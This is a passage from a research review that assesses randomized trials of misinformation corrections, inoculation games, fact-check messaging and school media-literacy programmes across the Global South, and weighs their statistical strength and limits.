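The ten-country trial gave little support to the idea that each nation has a fixed resistance to correction, and results within Brazil are mixed. Corrections failed there on Zika and on the 2018 rumours but did better on yellow fever, and Brazilians who received a free six-month newspaper subscription became better at identifying misinformation. This evidence counts less heavily against Badrinathan and Chauchard, who would reply that online panels recruit people for whom conditions are already good.

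Their view makes a sharper prediction about people within one country. The same correction should do less for villagers who read poorly or distrust the sender than for educated city-dwellers, and the gap should shrink when someone removes the obstacle. For example, reading a fact-check aloud should help weak readers far more than good ones. Showing that a trusted messenger works in India is not enough to support this view, because the benefit of a clearer message or a better-liked messenger is also consistent with the rival view. Messengers matter in America too, where Republicans correcting fellow Republicans have been among the most effective. Stronger evidence for local conditions would be that the choice of messenger makes a bigger difference where trust is lower.

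Such comparisons need very large samples. Suppose a correction has an effect of d = 0.2 in a city and 0.1 in the surrounding villages. For 80% power, researchers would need about 780 people to detect the city effect and about 12,500 to detect the difference between city and villages. They would have to reach half of the 12,500 in the villages, where online panels barely exist. They also face an ethical problem with the cleanest design, which is to show some people a rumour and withhold the correction until the end. Badrinathan and Chauchard consider this a grey area in places where rumours have led to lynchings.

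## Inoculation games and messages tested outside Western samples

Inoculation happens before people see a rumour, so it doesn't depend on getting a correction into encrypted group chats. Researchers have tried it in India, Indonesia, Jordan and elsewhere, mostly through short games. Some of these trials found that people became better at judging what they read, while others found no improvement. Researchers also dispute some of the early positive results.

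### How Bad News works

The best-known inoculation game is Bad News, a free browser game with versions in over 20 languages and more than a million players. As Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe it in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, the player acts as someone who spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers and credibility. On each turn, the player sees posts that look like tweets and decides what to do next.

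In a hypothetical turn about emotional language, the player chooses between a sober post about a food recall and one that tells parents a company is poisoning their children. The frightening post wins followers. If the player picks the sober one, the game encourages them to try the other. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling, which means provoking outrage. The player's own fake posts are the weakened dose in the vaccine analogy.

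In the first evaluation, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing the game. They rated the false headlines lower afterward.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren (2020) then ran the first test across cultures, reported in *Prebunking interventions based on "inoculation" theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation across cultures*. About 5,000 people in Sweden, Germany, Poland and Greece played translated versions of the game and afterwards rated manipulative posts as less reliable. This shows that the game still works in translation, but it is weak evidence about the Global South, since all four countries are in the European Union and have high literacy and widespread internet access. The players had also chosen to play, and there was no control group to show whether ratings would have fallen anyway on a second test.

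### Discernment or suspicion

People who play the game Bad News may rate false headlines lower because they have become more sceptical of headlines in general. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham made this objection in a 2023 meta-analysis, which they and Seabrooke summarize. They also argue that discernment, the gap between average ratings of true and false items, can grow when people only become more suspicious.

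Suppose a reader rates her trust in four headlines on a seven-point scale, giving the two true ones 7 and 4 and the two false ones 5 and 2. The game makes her harsher on anything she isn't sure about, and she now gives the true headlines 7 and 2 and the false ones 3 and 1. She still ranks the four headlines in the same order and still trusts one false headline more than one of the true ones, even though the gap between her average ratings for true and false headlines has grown from 2 to 2.5, which looks like an improvement.

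To avoid this, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used receiver operating characteristic analysis, a form of signal detection analysis. Its main score is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The reader in the example scores 0.75 both before and after the game, because she puts three of the four true-false pairs in the right order. A separate score measures how readily people call headlines false overall.

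In a reanalysis of existing data on the Bad News game, playing it made people more suspicious but, in all but two cases, no better at telling true news from false. In one experiment with 1,216 players, the effect was d = 0.37 on suspicion and 0.02 on telling true from false.

One of the two exceptions was the first evaluation. The researchers had invented its false headlines, while its true ones had received so much press coverage that players rated them almost as high as the scale allowed. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a test like this cannot show whether players got better at telling real news from fake. The other came from India.

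### Bad News in India

Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023), in *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, tested the game Bad News on 1,002 adults reached through Indian universities. Participants rated eight Indian headlines before the game and eight different ones afterwards, with two true and six false each time. They rated the false headlines as less reliable after the game and the true ones as more reliable. In the reanalysis, their ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by d = 0.45, far more than in any other Bad News trial that Seabrooke and colleagues list.

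But there was no control group, and everyone saw the two sets of headlines in the same order. If the second set was easier, scores would have improved even if people had learned nothing. Seabrooke and colleagues tested this in May 2024 with 150 Indian nationals on the survey platform Prolific, using the same headlines but randomly choosing which set each person saw first. Average sorting scores were 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and people did not become significantly more suspicious either. The trial had 95% power to detect a gain of d = 0.30.

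Easier headlines don't fully explain the difference between the two trials, because the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should then have improved too, and they did not. The headlines were older by 2024, and people may have recognised some of them. The samples also differed, and with only two true headlines in each test, one badly chosen item can move the score a lot. Neither trial had a control group, and both recruited educated people, so they are weak evidence about rural India. I still put more weight on the null result, because its design was better and it agrees with most of the other Bad News trials.

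### Games built for local players

Bad News rewards players for spreading falsehoods, which makes it a poor fit for Indonesia, where spreading false information is a crime. Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger (2024), in *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information*, tested a game in which the player instead protects friends and relatives from hoaxes. Gali Fakta ("dig up the facts") looks like a WhatsApp group chat. In one turn, a character shares a social media post in which a favourite musician asks for money, and the player has to say whether it is genuine. The clue is that the account has no verification symbol. Players who answer wrongly see an explanation. The game has ten such choices and takes about five minutes.

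The trial had 1,006 participants, who played either Gali Fakta or Tetris and then rated seven true and seven false headlines from Indonesian social media. Gali Fakta players rated the false headlines about 0.19 points less accurate on a five-point scale than Tetris players did, and were about 0.22 points less willing to share them. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of true headlines, and the gap between ratings of true and false headlines was wider among Gali Fakta players. Facciani and colleagues did not use the sorting score that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recommend, so some of that difference could come from a change in how people used the scale. They also excluded 191 people who did not answer a question about their politics, and because that question came after the game, the exclusions could have made the two groups less alike.

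About three-quarters of the participants had a tertiary education and 82% lived in cities. The trial therefore provides good evidence about Indonesians who are comfortable online, but little about other Indonesians.

The Jordanian trial is more informative about the scepticism objection, because one of its treatments was almost designed to produce the problem. Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Fake*, a World Bank study, recruited Jordanians through Facebook advertisements and ran the whole experiment inside WhatsApp, where a simple chatbot led people through the game. Players judged messages from fictional characters and learned to spot emotional appeals, false experts and doctored documents or images. The 2,851 people who finished belonged to five groups:

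- One group played the full game, which included both misleading messages and harmless ones.
- Another played a shorter version with only misleading messages.
- A third read infographics about misinformation.
- A placebo group read infographics about road safety.
- A control group went straight to the test.

Everyone then judged whether six invented COVID-19 headlines, three of them misleading, used misinformation techniques. Players of the full game told the two kinds apart better than the placebo group did, by 0.29 standard deviations (the same unit as d). They were more suspicious of the misleading headlines and less suspicious of the harmless ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical of everything.

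The short game increased suspicion of misleading headlines more than the full game did (0.31 standard deviations against 0.16), but did not make players better at recognising harmless ones. It also reduced their willingness to share both the misleading headline (by 0.33 standard deviations) and the harmless one (by 0.26). The full game reduced willingness to share the misleading headline by almost as much, without affecting the harmless one. A test using only misleading headlines would have favoured the short game, which is also quicker and had fewer dropouts.

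This suggests that general scepticism comes from a game's design, and that designers can avoid it by including examples of genuine news. Seabrooke and colleagues similarly suggest that Bad News may fail to improve players' ability to tell true news from false because it gives them so little practice at recognising true news.

The gains in Jordan may not extend to the whole country. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the population, and when Dugas and colleagues reweighted it to match, the games no longer had a significant effect. The games may do less for the under-sampled groups, or the estimate may only have become less precise because a few people had to represent many. About 31% of those who started did not finish, and Dugas and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit.

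In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) applied the same idea to online fraud in India. They assigned 3,000 people to play a scam-spotting game for 15 minutes, to watch awareness videos and read safety tips, or to play a simple running game. The test had five scams and five genuine offers. The scam game improved recognition of scams more than the awareness material did, and the gain was still there 21 days later. Both kinds of training also made people more wary of genuine offers such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off by the follow-up.

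If that pattern holds for news, suspicion would be a temporary side effect of learning. But Roy and colleagues followed up with only the two trained groups after 21 days. Without follow-up data from the untrained group, they cannot separate the effect of the training wearing off from the effect of taking the test again.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Genuine items in the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
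| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 adults, Indian universities | Before and after | 2 of 8 | Better sorting |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 Indian nationals online | Before and after, headline order varied | 2 of 8 | No gain |
| Facciani and colleagues | 1,006 Indonesians online | Tetris | 7 of 14 | Less belief in false headlines, no significant change for true ones |
| Dugas and colleagues | 2,851 Jordanians on WhatsApp | Road-safety infographics | 3 of 6 | Full game improved judgement of both kinds |
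| Roy and colleagues | 3,000 people in India | Running game, awareness material | 5 of 10 | Better at spotting scams, temporary distrust of genuine offers |
| Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* | 757 people, rural north India | Control group | Reported results concern misinformation | No effect |

Vaccine games have also reached French and Kinyarwanda speakers. *Improving Vaccine Attitudes through Interactive Games* reports that among players who were hesitant beforehand, 71% of Kinyarwanda speakers and 55% of French speakers said afterwards that they were likely to get vaccinated. These figures come from surveys before and after the game and probably overstate its effect. Some people who give hesitant answers in one survey will be less hesitant in the next even without playing, because their first answers were partly due to chance.

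### The inoculation researchers' reply

Supporters of inoculation have answered the objection mostly with new data. The reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues found that people sorted content better without becoming more suspicious. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered randomized trials of the game Bad Vaxx with 2,326 people. Players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports 13 surveys in which people watched either an inoculation video or highlights of Lionel Messi's career, then judged manipulative and neutral posts. The inoculation videos made people better at recognising manipulation.

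Written briefings may work too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a July 2026 trial in which American adults read briefings on 13 groups of misinformation strategies. More people dropped out of the trial groups that read about strategies (15%, against 8% in the other groups), but accounting for this did not reverse the main results.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Seabrooke and colleagues compare their meta-analysis with one by Lu and colleagues, which found that inoculation improves discernment but covered videos, texts and other formats as well as games. For the studies in both meta-analyses, Lu's team also found that inoculation mostly made people trust real news less. So the objection that inoculation lowers trust in real news holds up fairly well for the early games, but much less well for newer games and videos.

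Adding practice to the old game, Bad News, also helps a little. In an experiment with 2,558 people, players who did exercises with feedback after the game became much less suspicious than those who only played. Their sorting also improved, but only by d = 0.06, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible.

The newer trials cited here took place in Europe and the United States, so evidence from the Global South still comes mainly from Indonesia and Jordan. Static messages have done less well than games. The infographics in Jordan had no significant effect on how well people judged headlines. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2024) tested six short messages on 6,816 people, who then read real climate disinformation. The disinformation weakened belief in climate change, and the messages gave almost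 no protection. Several of the messages tried to build trust in scientists or positive feelings about climate action rather than show people how a manipulation technique works, so the result is stronger evidence against messages in general than against technique training.

### Why a trial can find nothing

A null result can mean that inoculation does not work on the people in the trial, but it can also mean that they never received it, did not understand it, or learned something the test could not detect.

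The clearest example of the first problem comes from the United States. Roozenbeek and colleagues bought advertisements on Twitter/X to show some users a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and others an unrelated video, and compared what the two groups posted. They gave the platform a list of 967,640 accounts. To protect privacy, the platform aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the listed accounts and filled the remaining places with other users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users then saw a video. As a result, about 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had seen one, and the researchers could not tell which people those were.

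If the video changed its viewers' posts by d = 0.2, the average change across everyone on the list would be only 0.015, which takes about 70,000 people per group to detect. The larger of the two studies had more than that, but effects on real behaviour are usually much smaller than effects in surveys. If the effect among viewers were 0.05, the researchers would have needed over a million people per group. Some members of the control group may also have seen the video, which would shrink the difference between groups further.

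The Twitter/X result therefore rules out little beyond a large effect on posting. The data were so noisy that the researchers found statistically significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they compared posts over a few hours or several days.

A later trial on Instagram was more successful. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British users a 19-second video and tested them with Instagram's own quiz feature. Users who had been shown the video did better. The advertisement went to 375,597 users but only 806 took the quiz, so the result covers only people who answer quizzes on Instagram.

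*Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* tested videos in an online pilot, two field studies and a YouTube study with 129,710 people. Some results were significant, but the videos did not consistently improve viewers' ability to recognise manipulation techniques. With samples that large, a lack of participants is very unlikely to be the reason. The test may have been the problem, because in focus groups and a further trial, most viewers found the videos entertaining and useful but were not used to rating a series of social media posts.

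This explanation is plausible, but anyone who believes in the videos could use it to excuse almost any null result. Researchers could check it by adding a few posts that nearly everyone in the area knows to be true or false. If people cannot sort even those on the rating scale, the scale is at fault. If they sort them easily and watching the videos still does not help them sort the rest, the videos probably did not work.

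The trial by Harjani and colleagues is the hardest to dismiss. Interviewers went door to door in rural north India with phones and tablets, so participants received the game, a WhatsApp-style adaptation called Join this Group. It had no detectable effect on how reliable people found misinformation, how confident they were, or whether they would share it. If the two groups were of equal size, the trial had about 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2, but only about 60% to detect one as small as the full game's effect on misleading headlines in Jordan, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

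Panizza, Camminga and colleagues (2025), in *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions*, look for reasons for this result. Only about a quarter of households in such areas are digitally literate, so many participants may have struggled to use the device. But Harjani's team found the same result among people who had entered the game's password correctly, which suggests that difficulty with the device was not the only reason.

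Panizza and colleagues also propose a deeper explanation, based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He distinguished everyday concepts, which people learn from ordinary life, from logical concepts, which have strict definitions and which people learn mainly at school. Someone who reasons with everyday concepts might say that smoking is harmless because his grandfather smoked all his life and is still healthy. A technique such as "false expert" is a logical concept. To use it, a player has to recognise the same abstract trick in a message about vaccines and in one about a politician. A game that only names the trick may not teach this to someone with little schooling.

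If they are right, the effect of a game should depend on years of schooling even among people who use their own smartphones daily, and a game that focuses on one concrete rumour should work better than one that teaches techniques. None of these trials tested either prediction. Harjani's result is consistent with the theory, but unfamiliar devices, a weak game and a modest sample could explain it about as well.

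The strongest evidence that a game itself has failed comes from people who clearly played it and learned its lessons. In Seabrooke's trial, three-quarters of the Indian participants could still identify the trolling badge at the end, but they were no better at sorting headlines than before the game.

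## Messenger, channel, dose and audience: trials that compare them

To test whether local conditions decide if corrections work, researchers need to change one condition at a time. The most debated are who receives a message, who sends it, how it arrives and how much of it people get. Trials in India, Zimbabwe, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa bear on these, though some tested media literacy training rather than corrections, and several changed more than one condition at once.

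### The same tips for different audiences

In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested versions of these tips on three groups around the American elections of 2018 and the Indian election of 2019. They recruited 4,907 Americans and 3,273 Hindi-speaking Indians online, and picked 3,744 people at random from the voter rolls of a mostly rural part of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Interviewers visited this last group and read the survey aloud, because many could not read well.

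The two Indian groups differed in many ways that might matter. In the online group, 76% had a college degree and 90% used WhatsApp, compared with 6% and 11% in Uttar Pradesh.

Participants rated true and false headlines on a four-point accuracy scale. In the American sample, the tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.20 points and of true ones by 0.05, so discernment, the gap between the two ratings, rose by 0.146. In the online Indian sample, the tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.13 and of true ones by 0.07, and discernment rose by 0.063. In Uttar Pradesh, the tips had no detectable effect on either kind of headline.

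This result does not prove that an intervention can work on educated Indians and fail on villagers, though people often cite it as proof. The Uttar Pradesh and online groups differed in how they took the survey as well as in who they were, and a stranger reading headlines aloud in someone's home may get different answers from a web page. The tips' effect on false headlines was clearly smaller in Uttar Pradesh, by 0.118 points (standard error 0.035), but the gap in discernment was only 0.057 points (standard error 0.039) and could easily be chance. That gap was small because online Indians' discernment had itself improved little, as they had become more doubtful of true headlines too.

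The comparison between Americans and online Indians is more informative, because Guess and colleagues asked people questions about the tips to see who had taken them in. About 66% of Americans answered correctly, against 28% of online Indians. If the tips did nothing for people who failed these questions, dividing the average effect by the share who passed gives the effect on those who took the tips in:

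- United States: 0.146 / 0.66 = 0.22
- India, online: 0.063 / 0.28 = 0.22

By this estimate, the tips improved discernment equally among Indians and Americans who absorbed them, and the countries differed only in how many people did. This relies on the strong assumption that people who got a question wrong learned nothing from the tips. If some of those Indians did learn something, 0.22 is too high for India. Although the gain in discernment was the same, Indians who absorbed the tips became more sceptical of true headlines, lowering their ratings by 0.26 points, compared with 0.07 among Americans.

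Guess and colleagues also found that the tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both Indian samples. That would fit the idea that familiarity with online news matters more than living in a village, but the estimate is very imprecise because only about 400 people in the Uttar Pradesh group used WhatsApp.

### Trusted senders and fellow group members

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) is the best-known trial of a trusted sender in Africa, but it did not compare senders. All of its messages came from Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organization with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. In each of two weeks at the start of the COVID-19 lockdown, Kubatana sent a message about the virus to half of its subscriber lists on Monday and to the other half on Saturday, and surveyed everyone on the Thursday in between. The first message explained how the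 virus spread and why social distancing mattered, and the second debunked fake cures.

People who had already received the message scored about seven percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) higher on factual questions about its contents. The effect was similar in both weeks, so plain information did about as well as a correction.

Bowles, Larreguy and Liu also wanted to know how many people had broken the lockdown. Because few would admit it, they used a list experiment. Some respondents saw four harmless activities and said only how many they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting friends or family. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who made such a visit. That estimate was 37% among people still waiting for the message and 7% among those who had received it.

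A 30-point drop is large for one WhatsApp message, and list experiments are noisy. Only 868 people answered the surveys, or about 217 in each of the four groups that the calculation needs. If the number of activities people reported had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 57 points. The message probably reduced visits, but the 30-point estimate is too imprecise to plan a campaign around.

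Respondents were also only 1–2% of the people who received the messages, and all had subscribed to a human rights organization's newsletter. Since every message came from Kubatana, the trial cannot show how much Kubatana's reputation contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to send the same words under two names, one trusted and one not. AI-generated presenters may make such comparisons cheaper, because a designer can match the presenter to a community without changing the script.

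*'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!'* (2023), an experiment in India by Badrinathan and Chauchard, varied the source cited in a correction. About 5,100 people saw screenshots of an invented WhatsApp group in which one member posted a rumour and another corrected it. According to the researchers' description in ThePrint, the second member sometimes cited an authority, such as the Election Commission of India on a rumour about hacked voting machines, sometimes cited the fact-checking site Alt News, and sometimes gave no source.

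The corrections substantially reduced belief, even in rumours tied to group identity, and party loyalty did not consistently weaken their effect. Citing a source improved the correction in only a minority of cases, and never by much. Participants had no relationship with the people in the invented group, so personal trust cannot explain why a denial without a source worked. Perhaps seeing someone in the conversation disagree was enough. The experiment did not test whether a correction from a real cousin would do more than one from a stranger, which is what people who stress trust within Indian families would expect.

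Later results were weaker. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, ran an online experiment with 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment from another user refuting the post. In Brazil and India, corrections lowered belief in the false posts and willingness to share them by 0.07 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and most of these effects were not statistically significant. In the United Kingdom, the effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 points.

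The effects were smallest in Britain, probably because few people there believed the posts to begin with. The differences between countries could also be due to chance, or to people in each country seeing different posts. Adding a link to a news organization's fact-check, with its headline visible, made no significant difference. The corrections did not make people doubt the true posts.

Altay and colleagues point to a pattern in earlier research that may explain why the sender seems so important. Corrections from experts do better than others when reviewers compare separate studies, but those studies also differ in topic, wording and participants. When researchers vary only the source within one experiment, the content of the correction tends to matter more than who sends it, and the World Health Organization did about as well as anonymous Facebook users. Most of the experiments they draw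 on come from rich countries. The source might matter more where trust is lower, but the Indian and Brazilian results so far show little evidence of this.

A trusted partner can still help by getting people to take part. In *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, an interview with Masih (2025), Badrinathan credited much of the success of the Bihar school programme to Jeevika, a state agency with a very good local reputation, because parents trusted it enough to send their children. Jeevika also sponsored the control group's classes, so its reputation may explain why students attended, but it cannot alone explain why those in the media literacy classes learned more about misinformation.

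### Forty combinations on Facebook Messenger

Many trials compare one format with no intervention, but Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) compared many formats at once in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. They recruited 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians through Facebook advertisements and ran the experiment through a Messenger chatbot. Participants said whether they would share true and false posts about COVID-19 treatments, publicly on their Timeline or privately through Messenger.

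In the first stage, each of 4,761 participants received one of seven messages, such as a training video or tips, or no message. They also saw one of four kinds of label on false posts, or no label. An algorithm increasingly assigned participants the treatments that had worked best for similar people before them. With 40 combinations, some tested on as few as 89 people, the best one probably led partly by luck. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore tested the two best messages and the two best labels on 10,531 new participants.

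Without treatment, people were willing to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones. The treatments changed sharing of false posts as follows.

| Treatment | Change in false posts shared (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-check flag on the post | −0.6 | −2.8 to 1.6 |
| Related articles from verified sources | +0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 |
| Facebook's tips | −2.0 | −4.1 to 0.2 |
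| Accuracy prompt | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.4 |

None of the four significantly changed how willing people were to share true posts. Offer-Westort and colleagues conclude that the prompt works here and that flags and related articles do not. The table is stronger evidence that the prompt works than that it works better than the others. The interval for the flag includes the prompt's effect of −2.3, and the two estimates differ by only 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 each. The flag may therefore have reduced sharing as much as the prompt did.

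People were slightly more willing to share false posts privately than publicly (41.9% against 38.7%), but more willing to share true posts publicly than privately. Some presumably suspected that the false posts were false and did not want to be seen sharing them. This is a problem in places where most news travels through private chats, because embarrassment is one of the few checks on misinformation that doesn't need a fact-checker.

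Offer-Westort and colleagues also tested whether different people need different help. Using data from the first stage, they derived a rule that assigned 79% of people to the prompt and the rest to the tips. They estimated that following it would cut false sharing by 3.3 points, more than the prompt alone. The people assigned to tips were less digitally skilled on average, and they were willing to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips, against 55.5% after the prompt. This fits the 16-country study's finding about prompts, which only remind people of what they already know. Offer-Westort and colleagues did not preregister the rule, but they tested it on people whose answers they had not used to derive it.

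In Uttar Pradesh, tips did not help an audience with few digital skills, but in Kenya and Nigeria they helped the less skilled most. Even the least skilled Kenyans and Nigerians in the trial, however, had a Facebook account and could hold a conversation with a chatbot. "Low digital literacy" covers both them and people who have never used WhatsApp, so advice that helps the first group may mean nothing to the second.

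None of these trials sent the same message through two different channels, so they provide more evidence about format than about channel. Whether a fact-check works better in a WhatsApp group than on a Facebook page remains largely untested.

### How much is enough

*Countering Misinformation Early*, by Amar and colleagues, provides the main evidence that people need more than a single message. It reports a trial of a school programme in Bihar, with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In half the villages, students took four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, two or three weeks apart, with homework in between. In one exercise, a student played a parent who repeats a rumour at dinner, and another had to respond. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so both groups spent the same time with a teacher.

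In the weeks after the last class, interviewers asked the students to judge four true and four false health stories, only two of which had come up in class. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher among students who had taken the media literacy classes. When the researchers phoned a random subset of 2,059 students about four months later, the gain was 0.26. Students who had taken the classes were also better at judging political stories from the 2024 election (0.31), though the classes had avoided politics. Their parents, who had not attended the classes, were better at judging health stories by 0.27.

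The classes also made students slightly more doubtful of true stories at first, but this effect was no longer detectable four months later. Unlike Badrinathan's training in Gaya, the classes showed no sign of working differently for supporters of different parties.

Amar and colleagues say that they lacked the money to vary the number of classes, so their trial did not isolate the effect of the extra hours. Students who attended only one class showed no gain, and most outcomes improved only among those who attended three or more. That looks like a dose effect, but the students who kept coming back were probably keener to begin with. The single hour of training in Gaya produced no overall gain, but that trial taught adults about politics during an election campaign, so the two trials differ in more than length. Randomly assigning some villages to one class and others to four would test the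 effect of dose. According to Schoenberger, the next study, in Brazilian public schools, will instead compare two ways of teaching.

The longest trial outside schools ran for six months in South Africa, and Bowles, Croke and colleagues report it in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* gives the sample as 8,947 Facebook users. Participants received three Africa Check fact-checks every two weeks, roughly 40 in all, and became better at spotting political and health misinformation that the fact-checks had not covered.

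Participants received the fact-checks in several forms. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* reports that short text messages and a podcast with empathetic language did most to reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, so length did not seem to be what helped. The Duke Center for International Development adds that the gains in spotting new misinformation were larger when people were paid to read or listen. Payment is the closest any of these trials came to varying dose at random, since it changed how much of the same material people took in, but it could also have made them try harder on the test.

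More messages can also drive people away. Kubatana normally sent one WhatsApp message a week but sent three a week during the Zimbabwean trial. Survey responses halved in the second week, and four people unsubscribed, which was unusually many for Kubatana.

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's 2024 evidence brief, *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*, concluded that neither brief nor intensive programmes reliably produce lasting gains, and advised policymakers to use cheap, brief ones just before elections. The Bihar result is evidence against that conclusion, at least for a well-run programme with specially recruited teachers. The advice may still be right, because a programme's effect on a country also depends on how many people it reaches.

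### From the people in a trial to a whole population

A campaign's average effect on a population is the share of people it reaches, times the share of those who take it in, times the effect on people who take it in. The table below compares three campaigns using effects from the trials. The reach figures of 40% and 5% are invented for illustration.

| Campaign | Reached | Take it in | Effect on them (standard deviations) | Average effect on everyone |
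| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tips in a social media feed | 40% | 28% | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| Four school classes | 5% | 74% | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| A newsletter like Kubatana's | 0.5% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.001 |

The tips had an average effect of 0.11 on false headlines in the online Indian sample, or 0.39 if only the 28% who understood them benefited. Students in the classes had become better at rejecting false health stories by 0.33 after four months, with average attendance of 74%. If the benefit grows in proportion to attendance, a student who attended every class would gain about 0.45. Kubatana's 27,000 subscribers were about 0.5% of Zimbabwe's estimated 5.2 million WhatsApp users, and the figure in the table is based on the generous assumption that every subscriber read the messages.

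The tips come out ahead even though they have a much smaller effect on the average person who sees them than the classes have on the average student. Their lead would not last long, because Guess and colleagues could no longer detect any effect in India in a second survey a few weeks later, whereas the classes' effect was measured after four months. If each student also passed on the lessons to one parent, and the parent gained the 0.28 that the researchers measured on false stories, the classes' average effect would rise to about 0.031. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's advice is therefore reasonable for an election next week but poor for a health rumour that will still be around next year.

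If Indians took in the tips at the American rate of 66% (middle column), the average effect would rise from 0.044 to about 0.10, even if the tips reached no one new. Clearer wording or an easier format might achieve some of that increase.

The multiplication assumes that people reached by a real campaign would respond as well as the people in the trial, but they probably would not. In the second stage of the Kenyan and Nigerian trial, 27,758 people started a conversation with the chatbot and only 11,567 stayed long enough to receive a treatment. Those who left were probably less attentive than those who stayed, and a campaign has to work on them too. An average can also hide who benefits. A feed that reaches 40% of Indians reaches mostly those with smartphones, so people in rural Uttar Pradesh might get nothing from the campaign.

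### Different outcomes can look like different conditions

The trials measured different things, so contrasts between them are hard to read.

| Trial | What the researchers varied at random | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and India, tips | Tips or no tips | Accuracy ratings of true and false headlines |
| Zimbabwe, WhatsApp | Message before or after the survey | Knowledge of the message's contents, lockdown visits |
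| India, group chats | Whether anyone corrects the rumour, and which source they cite | Belief in that rumour |
| Kenya and Nigeria, Messenger | Messages and labels | Willingness to share posts |
| Bihar, schools | Media literacy or English classes | Judgement of mostly new stories, sharing, trust, behaviour |
| South Africa, WhatsApp | Fact-checks, their format, payment | Recognition of new misinformation, media habits |

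The Zimbabweans answered questions about a message they had just received from a trusted organization, while the Kenyans and Nigerians said whether they would share a post. Because these outcomes differ, comparing the results doesn't show that a message from a trusted organization works and a warning flag doesn't. A flag could lower belief without changing sharing, and in Porter and Wood's trial fact-checks did lower belief in Nigeria.

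In the Bihar trial, the effect of the same classes on the same students varied with the outcome measured. The classes improved discernment by 0.32 standard deviations and judgement about what to share by 0.21, but had no significant overall effect on two tests of behaviour, which offered students a newspaper subscription or a volunteer role countering rumours. The variation across these outcomes is as large as most of the differences between trials that people attribute to messenger, channel or dose.

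The best-supported condition for an effect is that people take the message in. In Guess and colleagues' trial, differences in whether people did so could explain the whole gap in discernment between Americans and online Indians, and in South Africa paying people for their attention increased the effect. Repetition over months probably helps too, but no trial here randomly varied the number of lessons or fact-checks. Experiments that varied the sender's identity found only weak evidence that it changes how much people believe.

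This evidence supports the claim that corrections do less good where conditions are worse. It gives little support to the stronger claim that bad conditions can cancel a correction's effect on someone who has received and understood it. The null result in rural Uttar Pradesh came from a test of general tips, and the studies of flags in Kenya and Nigeria measured only sharing. The best evidence for the stronger claim is still the 2018 rumour experiment in Minas Gerais.

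## The case that AI dialogue succeeds where other corrections fail

People believe the same false claim for different reasons, but a fixed correction gives them all the same argument. Suppose two people think the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, one because of how a nearby building collapsed and the other because of unusual share trades in the days before. A fact-check about the building gives the second person no reason to change her mind. Supporters of AI dialogue think this is why corrections have had so little success with conspiracy theories, and that a chatbot can do better by answering the reasons each person gives.

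Earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs had small effects. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples and found an average of about 0.16. PsyPost adds that arguments about the dates, timelines and numbers in a particular theory worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical.

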